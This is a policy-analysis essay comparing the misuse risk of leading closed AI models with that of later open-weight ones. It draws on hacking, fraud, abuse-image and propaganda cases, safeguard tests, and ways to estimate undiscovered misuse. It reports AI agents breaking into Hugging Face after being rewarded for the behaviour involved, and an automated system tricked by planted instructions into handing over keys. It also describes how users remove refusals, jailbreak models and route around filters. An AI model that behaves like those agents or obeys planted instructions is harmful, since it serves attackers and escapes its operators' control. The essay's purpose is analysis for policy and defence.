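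A head start of even a few months could still greatly help a state preparing a cyberattack. A thief can also improve a stolen model through post-training, as Z.ai did with its own base model to produce GLM-5.3. The stolen model could therefore remain useful after an equivalent of the original is free to download.

### Permanent harms

If the first model caused a permanent catastrophe, the number of later models would not matter. A state with a strategic monopoly might also stop its rivals from building them. On this view, comparing a few months of the first model with years of later models is a mistake, because those years might never come.

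But the first model may not cause a harm, even if that harm would be permanent. Suppose again that the first developer has a 10% chance of an accident and that each of ten later developers has a 2% chance, but that any accident would be a permanent catastrophe. The total chance of catastrophe is about 26%. The first model accounts for 10 percentage points of that, and the later models for the other 16. Permanence lowers the later models' share only slightly, because there is a 90% chance that the first model causes no catastrophe and the later models still pose a risk.

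This calculation treats each developer's risk as independent. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that every model at the capability level is uncontrollable, whoever builds it, and a 90% chance that none is. All of the risk would then come from the first model, because later models could cause a catastrophe only if the first already had.

The risk probably comes partly from the first model to reach a capability and partly from the cheaper models that follow. Models at the same capability level share some dangerous abilities, but their developers train and contain them differently. Both abilities and training contributed to the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents could find and exploit unknown flaws, as other models soon will be able to, and OpenAI had rewarded some of the behaviour that led to the attack.

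### Harms for which the argument holds

The argument is strongest for concentration of power, because only a developer that is ahead of its rivals can dominate them. This harm also has the least direct evidence.

For loss of control, there is evidence from real accidents. Most of this risk comes from the first model until another developer reaches the same capability level. After that, the main source of risk depends on how many others reach that level and how well they contain their models. For theft, the argument holds as long as the stolen weights offer a capability that no downloadable model has.

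The argument is weak for common crime, such as fraud and ransomware. As in the worked example, the first model has safeguards, and criminals have years to use the models that follow it. They also don't need the most capable model if a cheaper one is good enough. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly treat terrorism as a danger that grows when capable AI spreads. They propose to keep capable AI from "rogue actors" by controlling AI chips, protecting weights and adding safeguards, and warn that open-weight models increase the risk.

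## The argument that later open copies are the main danger

In the worked example of misuse, attackers succeed 60 times with the first model and 960 times with the open-weight models that follow. People who think the later models are the main danger expect real misuse to look something like this. People whom no company would accept as customers can get an open-weight model. Its safeguards do little to stop them, each attempt costs them less, and nobody can withdraw the model once it is released.

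### Who gains access

Many closed models are already available to anyone who pays for them, so a later open-weight model adds few ordinary users. The important new users are people whom a closed model's developer would have refused, caught or scared off.

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe explains that attackers using a closed model had to keep creating fake accounts and talk the model into helping. The developer also kept logs, which could later reveal their methods and targets. Saxe believes this risk limited attackers' use of AI agents until the open-weight model GLM-5.2 removed it in June 2026. If he is right, open-weight models appeal most to the users with the worst intentions, because those users have the most to hide.

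The same month, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) takes this to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep powerful hacking tools from malicious users.

It is less clear how many attackers an open release adds. Saxe estimates that GLM-5.2 runs on eight H200 chips, AI processors that most people don't own. But he expects criminals to sell access to such models, as they already sell malware and stolen passwords. Attackers would then not need their own server or the skill to run one.

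### Refusals

SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, tested GLM-5.2 on hacking tasks and on biology tasks with both harmless and harmful uses. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test.

CAISI got a more mixed result. It gave GLM-5.2 30 requests that openly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, and the model refused most of them, even when the testers used publicly known tricks to get around its training. But it refused none of the 10 tasks that involved building an exploit with no stated bad purpose. An attacker can leave out the purpose, so SaferAI's result is probably closer to what a careful attacker would get.

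Both tests measured the model as Z.ai released it. CAISI calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because someone who runs it privately can also remove the refusals. Many users don't have to do this themselves. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of versions of advanced models with their safeguards removed.

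Closed models have weaknesses too. When the non-profit Far.ai examined Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google and Grok 4.5 from xAI, it discovered hundreds of universal jailbreaks, according to The Next Web. These are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. But developers of closed models can fix such weaknesses for every user at once, which Z.ai cannot do.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

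Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI studied what a determined attacker could do with an open-weight model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain the model but could not have built one like it. Acting as this attacker, they trained gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, to be as dangerous as they could make it.

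The retrained model almost never refused unsafe requests, and its general capabilities stayed about the same. It also improved substantially in biology, partly because it no longer refused. Even so, it scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests, and it was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On tests by the biosecurity group SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1.

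Retraining made little difference to hacking ability. Scores on professional-level capture-the-flag exercises rose by less than the margin of error. Neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss completed any of the five simulated network exercises without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches too soon.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach OpenAI's "High" level of danger in biology or hacking. For biology, "High" means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk small because some other open-weight model already did about as well on most biology tests. They had not retrained the other models, so gpt-oss may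 have added even less risk than the comparison suggests.

The reassuring result about hacking was soon out of date. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. OpenAI then began planning as though every new model might reach the "High" level. By August 2026, it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the more dangerous "Critical" level, according to its announcement *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

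Open-weight models also improved. By July 2026, Kimi K3 had finished AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a network once. That network differs from the five OpenAI used, but finishing the attack takes the planning and persistence that gpt-oss lacked. Developers want those abilities for ordinary work, so an open-weight model can become better at hacking even if nobody trains it to hack.

The result about refusals has held up much better, since testers have also bypassed refusals in newer open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open-weight models might reach "High" if progress continued, and that this could happen through many small improvements without any one release standing out.

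### Cheaper attempts

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that cybersecurity has long depended on a shortage of skilled attackers. Tailored attacks took expert labour, so attackers saved them for valuable targets and sent everyone else generic automated attacks. AI agents can tailor attacks to thousands of targets, and only a few have to succeed for the attacker to make a profit.

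If an attempt costs c and a success earns V, an attacker breaks even when the share of attempts that succeed is:

p = c / V

Suppose a successful attack earns $2,000. If each attempt takes $400 of human labour, one in five must succeed for the attacker to break even. At $50 per attempt, roughly the advertised price of a long run with GLM-5.2, the figure is one in 40, and at $1 it is one in 2,000. As attempts get cheaper, attackers can profit from small companies and individuals who were once not worth the effort.

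The worked example assumed that attackers make 400 attempts a month with open-weight models, fewer than they make with the first model. If low prices raised that to 2,000 a month, attackers would succeed 4,800 times in the two years instead of 960, and the first model's share of the misuse would fall to about 1%.

Repeated attempts are more useful for finding flaws in published software than for attacking a live system. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries at each professional-level exercise to solve 75% of them. A well-funded attacker could make that many tries when searching published software, since nobody would notice the failures. Hundreds of failed attempts against a live system could alert its defenders.

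### A release that nobody can reverse

AISI says that openly releasing a model with dangerous capabilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Downloaded copies are permanent, but how long they stay dangerous depends on their targets. An exploit for a flaw in a web browser stops working on each computer that installs the fix. A model that can find new flaws stays dangerous for longer, until other people have fixed most of the flaws it can find.

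Permanence also matters less while developers keep releasing stronger open-weight models. Few attackers will care about a two-year-old model if they can download a much better one. Permanence matters most if a government or a developer decides that open release has gone too far, because stopping the next release leaves the risk from the models already published.

### Brockman's warning and the interests on each side

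Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, warned in *The Defender’s Window* in August 2026 that an open-weight model due at the end of that month "seems likely to significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He did not name the model, but he linked to GLM-5.3, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*.

OpenAI sells closed models, which compete with free models of similar ability. In his post, Brockman also recommends several OpenAI products for defence, although he says competitors offer suitable tools too. But he does not ask for a ban on open-weight models. He urges companies to find and fix their security flaws quickly, and he expects that AI may eventually favour defenders, partly because it can write safer software and prove mathematically that programs are secure.

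Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that OpenAI also signed an open letter urging the American government not to ban open-weight models. Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google signed it too, but Anthropic did not. Several supporters of open models also have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Hugging Face's business is sharing them. Artzi (2026) complains in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest "from all sides" has largely taken over the discussion.

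Tests by AISI and CAISI, which sell no models, also give reason to take follower risk seriously. They show that open-weight models are a few months behind the leading models and that their safeguards do little to stop an attacker. The tests don't establish how much damage will follow, so Brockman's warning goes beyond the evidence on that point.

### Defenders use open models too

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's defenders used GLM-5.2 to help respond. Closed models had not worked for this because of their guardrails, according to *When guardrails go wrong*, a letter by the AI researcher Andrew Ng. A defender investigating a break-in has to study the attacker's commands and code, so an automatic filter can easily mistake the investigation for an attack.

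Ng thinks the episode reverses the story that closed models with guardrails protect people from open ones. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face hack* goes further and argues that open models should be the foundation of cyber defence. The systems best able to stop an AI attack are either unreleased or available only to organisations that already have approval. A small company or a hospital may not have applied before an attack begins.

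Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues more broadly that open models give a company the same kind of tools that attackers have. Attackers can use AI to find flaws in the company's private software from the outside, while only the company can look for them from the inside.

The July incident is good evidence that defenders need capable models without clumsy filters, but those models don't have to be open-weight. *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026) mainly proposes making closed models' hacking abilities widely available, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse. Defenders could use these models freely, while attackers would avoid them for fear of being caught. Saxe accepts that follower models help attackers a great deal, but unlike people who want to restrict them, he wants American companies to release more open-weight models.

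In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), the cryptographer and security writer Bruce Schneier similarly wants the American government to make clear that it will not ban models with advanced hacking abilities. He worries that defenders would otherwise turn to Chinese models.

### Lambert's case for balance

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, has made one of the fullest arguments that open models help to balance attack and defence. In April 2026, he responded to Mythos Preview with *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published in his newsletter, Interconnects. He considered it a good compromise for open models to trail closed ones by 6 to 18 months, because the delay gives people time to watch a new capability before it spreads. Organisations could then adapt open models to strengthen their own software.

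Lambert also objected to letting one private company decide how secure the world's essential software should be. He argued that outsiders can judge a restricted model's danger more easily if they can study an open model of nearly the same ability. He expected a national ban on open models to fail, because another country would build them and gain the influence that came with them.

He did not think an open version of Mythos Preview would put a powerful weapon in every teenager's hands. He guessed that a model of that size might need about 100 H100 chips, costing around $10,000 a day, and special software to give it tools. But he accepted that hacking might turn out to be a red line for open release.

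Events have weakened his points about cost and delay. Open-weight models trailed by four to seven months on AISI's hacking tests, in most cases less than the shortest delay he had in mind. GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview on some tests, is also far smaller than the 8-trillion-parameter model he imagined. If it runs on eight chips, as Saxe estimates for GLM-5.2, running it would cost about $800 a day at the price Lambert assumed for each chip, which many criminal groups could afford.

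In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (October 2026), Lambert largely kept to his view that open models provide balance, though he admitted he was nervous about it.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, has argued that the systems that stop one attack can help to fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI replied that attackers adapt faster. According to The Next Web, he said that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot. Both could be right about different victims. A large technology company can adopt a new defence quickly, while a hospital may have to keep old equipment running and avoid interrupting care.

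*The dual-use gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to treating security as a contest between a good model and a bad one. A model may help a software company find a flaw, but it also helps attackers exploit a newly discovered flaw before users install the fix. Attackers can also use it to send more phishing messages to employees, which better software does little to prevent.

The balance can also change from one release to the next. The security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found that GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Both skills are useful to defenders. GLM-5.2 was much worse than the best closed models at building exploits, but GLM-5.3 improved mostly in that area.

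### Better defensive models and other obstacles

By the time attackers have an open-weight model, defenders may have a stronger closed one. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* applies this reasoning to AI that might try to take power from people. If the closed models are safe, people have about six months to prepare for dangerous open models with their help, and the closed models remain more capable afterwards. The argument fails if the closed models are not safe, and the post says nobody currently knows how to ensure AI has the right goals.

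For ordinary hacking, the stronger model helps only organisations that use it and install the fixes. Saxe thinks defenders have other advantages, because they outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check software before releasing it. They also have more reason than attackers to change, since skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation by traditional methods. He adds that AI that can deceive people in conversation has existed for several years without transforming crime. But these advantages belong to defenders as a group, and a small clinic benefits little from a technology company's computing power.

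Attackers also need more than a model. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model did better on self-contained technical tasks than on multi-stage attacks or open-ended research on real targets. Lambert cites an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from a Firefox user's computer. An attacker would still have to get the right people to visit the page and profit from the stolen files without being identified.

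These obstacles stop beginners more than experienced criminals, who already know how to reach victims and collect money. An open-weight model could therefore help existing groups do more damage long before it turns many new people into capable attackers. Someone trying to make a biological weapon also needs materials and laboratory skill, which are harder to obtain than software.

### How fast defences would have to improve

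There is strong evidence that open release stops developers from monitoring or banning users, that users can remove refusals, and that nobody can recall the copies. Lower running costs are also well documented. It is less certain how many more attacks people will attempt as a result. The damage depends heavily on how quickly defences improve.

The worked example can show how much. Attackers there succeed 40 times a month with open-weight models. Suppose that defences steadily reduce this number so that it halves every h months, and that the risk otherwise continues for ever. The eventual total is:

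total = 40 / (1 − 2^(−1/h))

| Time for monthly successes to halve | Eventual total with followers | First model's share of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | about 710 | 8% |
| 6 months | about 370 | 14% |
| 3 months | about 190 | 24% |

If defences improved quickly, they would prevent most of the damage that permanent access could otherwise cause. But the later models would still account for more misuse than the first unless the number of successful misuses fell by over two-thirds each month, which would require security to improve far faster than most organisations could manage.

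This result depends on the first model's safeguards stopping 95% of attempts. If they stopped none and later successes halved every six months, the first model would account for about 77% of the misuse.

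## Which models recorded misuse has used

In the worked example, attackers do most of their damage with open-weight models, whereas most documented cases of real hacking, fraud and propaganda involved closed ones. But the companies that run closed models write most of the reports, and they can't see what people do with a downloaded model.

The cases here are deliberate misuse, so they leave out accidents in testing such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

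### Hacking

In the best-known case, hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the agent did 80 to 90% of the work, from studying the targets to collecting their data. Anthropic disclosed the campaign in November 2025 in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

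Less than a year later, every type of attacker that Anthropic investigated was working in a similar way, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The report covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including these:

| Attacker | Targets | Use of Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe | Rebuilt malware automatically whenever security software detected it |
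| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Software companies and their customers, about 200 of them through one breach | Did nearly all the work of copying login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours |
| Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Searched network equipment for unknown flaws and found more than a dozen possible ones in a month |
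| One French-speaking activist | 42 political parties, media outlets and related bodies, at least 14 of them breached | Helped write an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, a website program |

All of these attackers used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which anyone could pay to use. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its most capable models, Fable and Mythos.

This is some evidence that restricting a first model works, but there are other possible explanations. Few people had access to Mythos Preview, and Fable 5 was on sale for only about the last three months of the period. Anthropic may also have missed some misuse. At least one criminal wanted a more advanced model and tried more than a dozen ways to reach a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released, all of which failed.

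Most of the attackers relied on familiar methods (stolen passwords, unpatched equipment and phishing) and used AI to carry them out faster and against more victims. Finding unknown flaws is the most likely exception, since it depends more on a model's ability. Anthropic does not say which model each attacker used, so it is hard to tell whether a cheaper one would have been enough.

Many attackers also made themselves harder to trace by stealing API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. An attacker with a stolen key uses the model for free, and the activity appears to come from the key's owner. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. This weakens Saxe's argument that fear of being traced kept attackers away from closed models, although Anthropic eventually caught the activist.

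Anthropic banned 832 accounts for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of them, or about 560, had used AI to make offensive tools such as malware. One attacker can hold many accounts, so there may be fewer attackers than accounts.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) described similar uses of Google's Gemini models by state-backed hackers from North Korea, Iran, China and Russia, who used them to research targets, write phishing messages and fix code. The group had not yet seen these hackers gain any ability that fundamentally changed the threat. The malware HONESTCUE sent requests to Gemini while running on a victim's computer and received part of its own code in reply. The requests looked harmless, so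 a filter that judged each one alone would probably have let them through.

The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a move from early experiments to industrial-scale use of AI. It also reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working zero-day exploit, which targets a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular system administration tool. The criminals planned to use it on a large scale, but mistakes in their code probably hindered them.

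Google inferred the use of AI from the code, which had textbook formatting and an invented severity score. beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* notes that Google did not believe the model was Gemini. The model could have been another company's closed one or an open-weight one running on the criminals' own computer. The case is good evidence that AI helped criminals find and exploit a new flaw, but it does not show which kind of model they prefer.

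### Chatbots sold to criminals

Some criminals buy access to chatbots advertised as having no restrictions, the best known of which is WormGPT. The security company SlashNext described the original WormGPT in July 2023, and its seller said it ran on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021. In 2025, another security company, Cato Networks, examined two newer chatbots sold under the same name. One appeared to pass its customers' requests to Grok, a closed model from xAI, with instructions that got around Grok's safeguards. The other appeared to use Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral.

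Xanthorox, a more recent service, claimed to have its own model, but Google Threat Intelligence Group found that it relied on commercial models with their safeguards bypassed. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* names Gemini as one of these models and also lists several open-source hacking tools.

A criminal brand name therefore says little about the model underneath, or about whether a developer could cut the service off.

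These services had become easier to find even before the strongest open-weight models arrived. In an earlier report, Google Threat Intelligence Group said the criminal market for AI tools matured in 2025, with several products offering help with phishing, malware and finding software flaws. It is harder to know how well they work. Sophos, a security company, collected examples advertised in 2026, several of them open-source, but did not check whether they did what their sellers promised.

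Criminals appear to be starting to run models themselves. Flashpoint, which sells information about online threats, collected more than 22 million posts about criminal uses of AI in the first half of 2026. It found that individual criminals increasingly ran open-source AI tools on their own machines and had less need for underground services. The posts don't prove that attacks took place, and many may be boasts or advertisements, but they are one of the few ways to observe people who have stopped using anyone else's service.

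### The Binance theft

Hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026. The Record reported that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Futurism's account of Binance's investigation, the hackers prepared for months, using sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool.

The tool belonged to Binance. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post that this was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

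The theft is hard to place on either side of the comparison because the attackers took over a system that already had access to the exchange. A rule about who may buy or download a capable model would not necessarily have stopped them. Anthropic describes a similar, smaller case in which a Russian-speaking criminal planted instructions in material that an AI company's automated testing system would read, and the system handed over the keys it held.

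The Binance theft also changes the result if one measures misuse in money. In an earlier attack, the same Russian-speaking criminal stole data and sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it. The Binance theft was at least 2,500 times as large, so one incident can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones.

### Sexual images

Open models have played a much larger part in the record of abusive images. In 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to find and remove child sexual abuse material online, counted 20,254 AI-generated images posted to one dark-web forum in a month. Its analysts examined 11,108 of them and judged that 2,978 broke British law. The charity warned that offenders could legally download everything they needed and then make images offline with no chance of detection.

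Video followed. The IWF found 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025.

Adults are targets too. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt counted nearly 35,000 downloadable files that adapt an open image model to depict a particular person. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times, and 96% of the files depicted women. Making a file took as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on an ordinary computer.

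Many users rely on "nudification" apps and websites instead of running a model themselves. In 2024, the San Francisco city attorney sued the operators of 16 such sites, which together had received more than 200 million visits in six months. It is often unclear which model a site runs, so these visits can't be divided between open and closed models.

The largest burst of such images came from a company's own service, xAI's Grok. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked it to undress people in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI limited the feature to paying customers, then said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

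The figures for Grok and the dark-web forum are not directly comparable, because the IWF counted images that analysts had judged illegal, while the Grok estimate includes many images of adults that may be legal in some countries. But the Grok episode shows that a closed model with weak safeguards can do more damage in two weeks than many downloaded models, because millions of people already have it in an app they use every day.

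Offenders can combine the two kinds of tool. In January 2026, the IWF reported finding sexual images of girls that a forum user said he had made with Grok. The user had then made a more severe image with another company's AI tool.

None of this misuse required the most advanced AI of the time. In 2023, open image models, which run on home computers, could already produce convincing abuse images.

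### Fraud

Scammers mostly use AI to write and translate messages. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes fraud networks, probably operating from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used ChatGPT for scripts, impersonation and conversations with victims.

One scam network in Cambodia targeted young men in Indonesia, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). It advertised a fake dating agency on social media, and a chatbot posing as a receptionist greeted those who replied. Human workers then used ChatGPT to write messages that pressed the victims to pay for a series of "missions". Before blocking each victim, the scammers tried to collect one last large payment, which they called the "kill". What they typed into ChatGPT suggested that they earned thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not confirm this.

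The largest recorded case used several companies' models. Anthropic found a Chinese app studio running more than 20 dating apps on which about three in four profiles were AI characters. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, posing as more than 4,700 characters. A small model from another company suggested replies for the human workers, and a third model edited photographs. The workers made the live video calls, which helped convince customers that the AI characters were real too.

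Language models have long been able to keep up a friendly conversation, so an open-weight model could probably have played the characters. The studio may have preferred Claude for its quality, or because resellers made it easy to access. Claude could not easily recognise the fraud, because each exchange looked like ordinary role-play and the charging happened elsewhere in the app.

For these scams, reaching victims mattered more than having the newest capabilities, because a model that writes slightly better messages adds little if nobody reads them. OpenAI thinks targeted advertisements were a main reason the Indonesian scam reached people.

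### Influence operations

Governments and firms also use AI to spread propaganda while hiding who is behind it. In October 2025, a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT, a closed model, to plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign.

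The user's reports also described hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. They mentioned trials of AI models run on local computers, including the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI could not confirm this, but it found posts online that closely matched the campaign's plans and did not appear to come from ChatGPT.

The refusal may have delayed the user, but it did not stop the campaign. The campaign had little effect. Its YouTube videos had single-digit view counts, and most of its posts on X received no response. According to one of the user's reports, a unit had written more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them (less than 0.3%) had received over 300 shares or comments.

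A message's audience size seems to depend more on who posts it than on who or what wrote it. A Russian network used one model and one prompt to generate seven posts for X. One of them got more than 150,000 views from an account with over 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views from an account with 827 followers.

Other cases support the same conclusion. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency that had used Claude to produce at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but few real people responded to them. Anthropic placed the operation in Category Two on the Breakout Scale, which rates an operation's reach from one to six. A Russian operation in the Central African Republic reached Category Four, mainly because it controlled a local radio station and could broadcast its material every day.

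OpenAI's newest report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026), covers one Russian and one Iranian operation. The Russian operation is the first that OpenAI has placed in Category Five. Its members mostly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). They also ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Much of what the centre published was original research by local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026).

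People therefore produced much of the public material for the widest-reaching operation OpenAI has recorded. By contrast, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an elaborate fake think tank that used AI-generated posts and reached only small audiences.

### Biology and weapons

Companies have not reported a biological attack that used their models. Anthropic has published five cases of researchers whose work could serve either medicine or weapons, but it does not claim that any of them meant harm.

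In May 2026, Anthropic's filters blocked a request to Claude for help with a grant application about making a virus more transmissible. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not sell its models. The platform's developers then built a system that sent a competitor's model the questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

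In the other case, a researcher used Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which were among Anthropic's weakest models, to plan work on bird flu over several weeks. The filters on stronger models would have blocked this use. Anthropic judged that the weaker models gave mostly clerical help with data and planning. The safeguards therefore reduced the help the researcher received but did not end the project.

Filters are less likely to block research that has an obvious medical use. In a third case, Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire grant application on how a family of viruses evades the immune system. The filters did not block it, partly because the project aimed to weaken the virus.

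Anthropic described six cases of misuse involving conventional weapons, in China, Russia and Yemen. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, test-fired the rocket, and asked Claude within hours why the test had failed. By the time Anthropic banned the group, it had built simulation tools that worked without Claude, so it could keep using them after the ban.

### Why counting cases is misleading

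The biggest problem with the record is that misuse of closed models is much easier to discover. If someone misuses GLM-5.3 on a private server, investigators may learn about it only if they seize the server or the attacker talks or leaves traces in the code.

Suppose that published reports describe 100 operations, 95 with closed models and 5 with open-weight ones. If one in every n operations comes to light, each reported case stands for n real ones. The true share of open-weight models then depends on how much easier it is to discover misuse of closed models:

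| Chance of discovery with a closed model, compared with an open-weight one | Open-weight models' true share of operations |
|---|---|
| The same | 5% |
| 10 times as high | 34% |
| 19 times as high | 50% |
| 100 times as high | 84% |

Nobody knows how much more likely misuse is to be discovered on a company's service than on a privately run model. If a company caught a third of the misuse on its service and only one private operation in 300 ever came to light, misuse on the service would be 100 times as likely to be discovered. One in 300 isn't an extreme assumption for activity on a criminal's own computer.

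Cases are also hard to count by model when an attacker uses more than one. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that this was becoming more common. One Chinese military researcher used Claude to build software for planning attacks on air defences, with targets in Taiwan, and connected it to a model on a private network. Anthropic's report lists this as misuse of Claude, but it might have been recorded as misuse of the other model if someone had found the private network first.

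Users sometimes don't know which model they are using. Anthropic accuses Moonshot, a competitor, of secretly sending almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presenting Claude's answers as Kimi's. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap access to "Claude" but sent the requests to a different model. Together, the two cases are a good reason not to rely on what customers say they used.

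Companies choose which cases to publish as well. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel, not as typical misuse. A routine fraud that used a two-year-old model is less likely to appear, so the reports probably make misuse look more advanced than it usually is. Companies may also prefer cases that reflect well on their safeguards or support the policies they want.

Public interest can affect which cases of misuse a company reports. For example, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two Chinese-linked groups of accounts that commented on American technology policy, including the effect of AI data centres on electricity prices. OpenAI has a direct interest in that debate. This doesn't make the report wrong, but a similar campaign about farm subsidies might not have received its own report.

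Listing misuse by model also hides whether a model gained some of its abilities from another. Anthropic says that operators linked to Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude between May and July 2026 to train Alibaba's Qwen models. If a criminal later uses Qwen for an attack, the attack will be listed under Qwen, even if training on Claude's answers contributed to the ability the criminal needed.

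### Data that would correct the record

Companies could measure how much misuse they miss by hiring testers to behave like attackers, without telling the staff who monitor the service, and counting how many the staff catch. If the staff caught 40 of 100 testers, a company with 200 known cases of misuse could estimate that there were about 500 in total. The estimate would be too low if real attackers hid better than the testers.

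Biologists have a similar method for counting animals, which compares two separate lists. Suppose that a company's detectors find 200 operations, outside tips point to 50, and 20 appear on both lists. The detectors found 20 of the 50 that outsiders knew about, or 40%, which again suggests a total of about 500. The general formula is:

total ≈ (found by detectors × found by outsiders) / found by both

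Companies already have some of the tips they would need to estimate the total number of operations from the overlap between two lists. Anthropic found a propaganda operation in Kenya through information from OpenAI, and the one in the Central African Republic through a group of investigators. The method works only if the two lists are independent. Operations that are easy to notice tend to appear on both, which makes the estimate too low.

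Neither method works for downloaded models, so investigators would have to start from victims or offenders. Incident-response firms could examine a random sample of attacks and record any sign of AI, even when they can't identify the model. Police could publish which models they find on seized computers. Companies that rent out servers could report how often they remove customers for misusing open-weight models. Seized computers would probably be the most informative, though most would belong to careless criminals, who are easier to catch.

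Companies could also test whether an attacker needed the model they used. They keep many of the requests that led to a ban, so they could give the same tasks to older and open-weight models. If a cheaper model such as GLM-5.2 completed most of them, restricting the newer closed model would have prevented little. If it failed, the attacker got help from the newer model that the cheaper one couldn't yet provide.

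### Which models dominate for each harm

| Harm | Models in most recorded cases | Were the newest abilities needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Closed models on general release | Rarely, except perhaps to find unknown flaws |
| Fraud | Closed models, often several at once | No |
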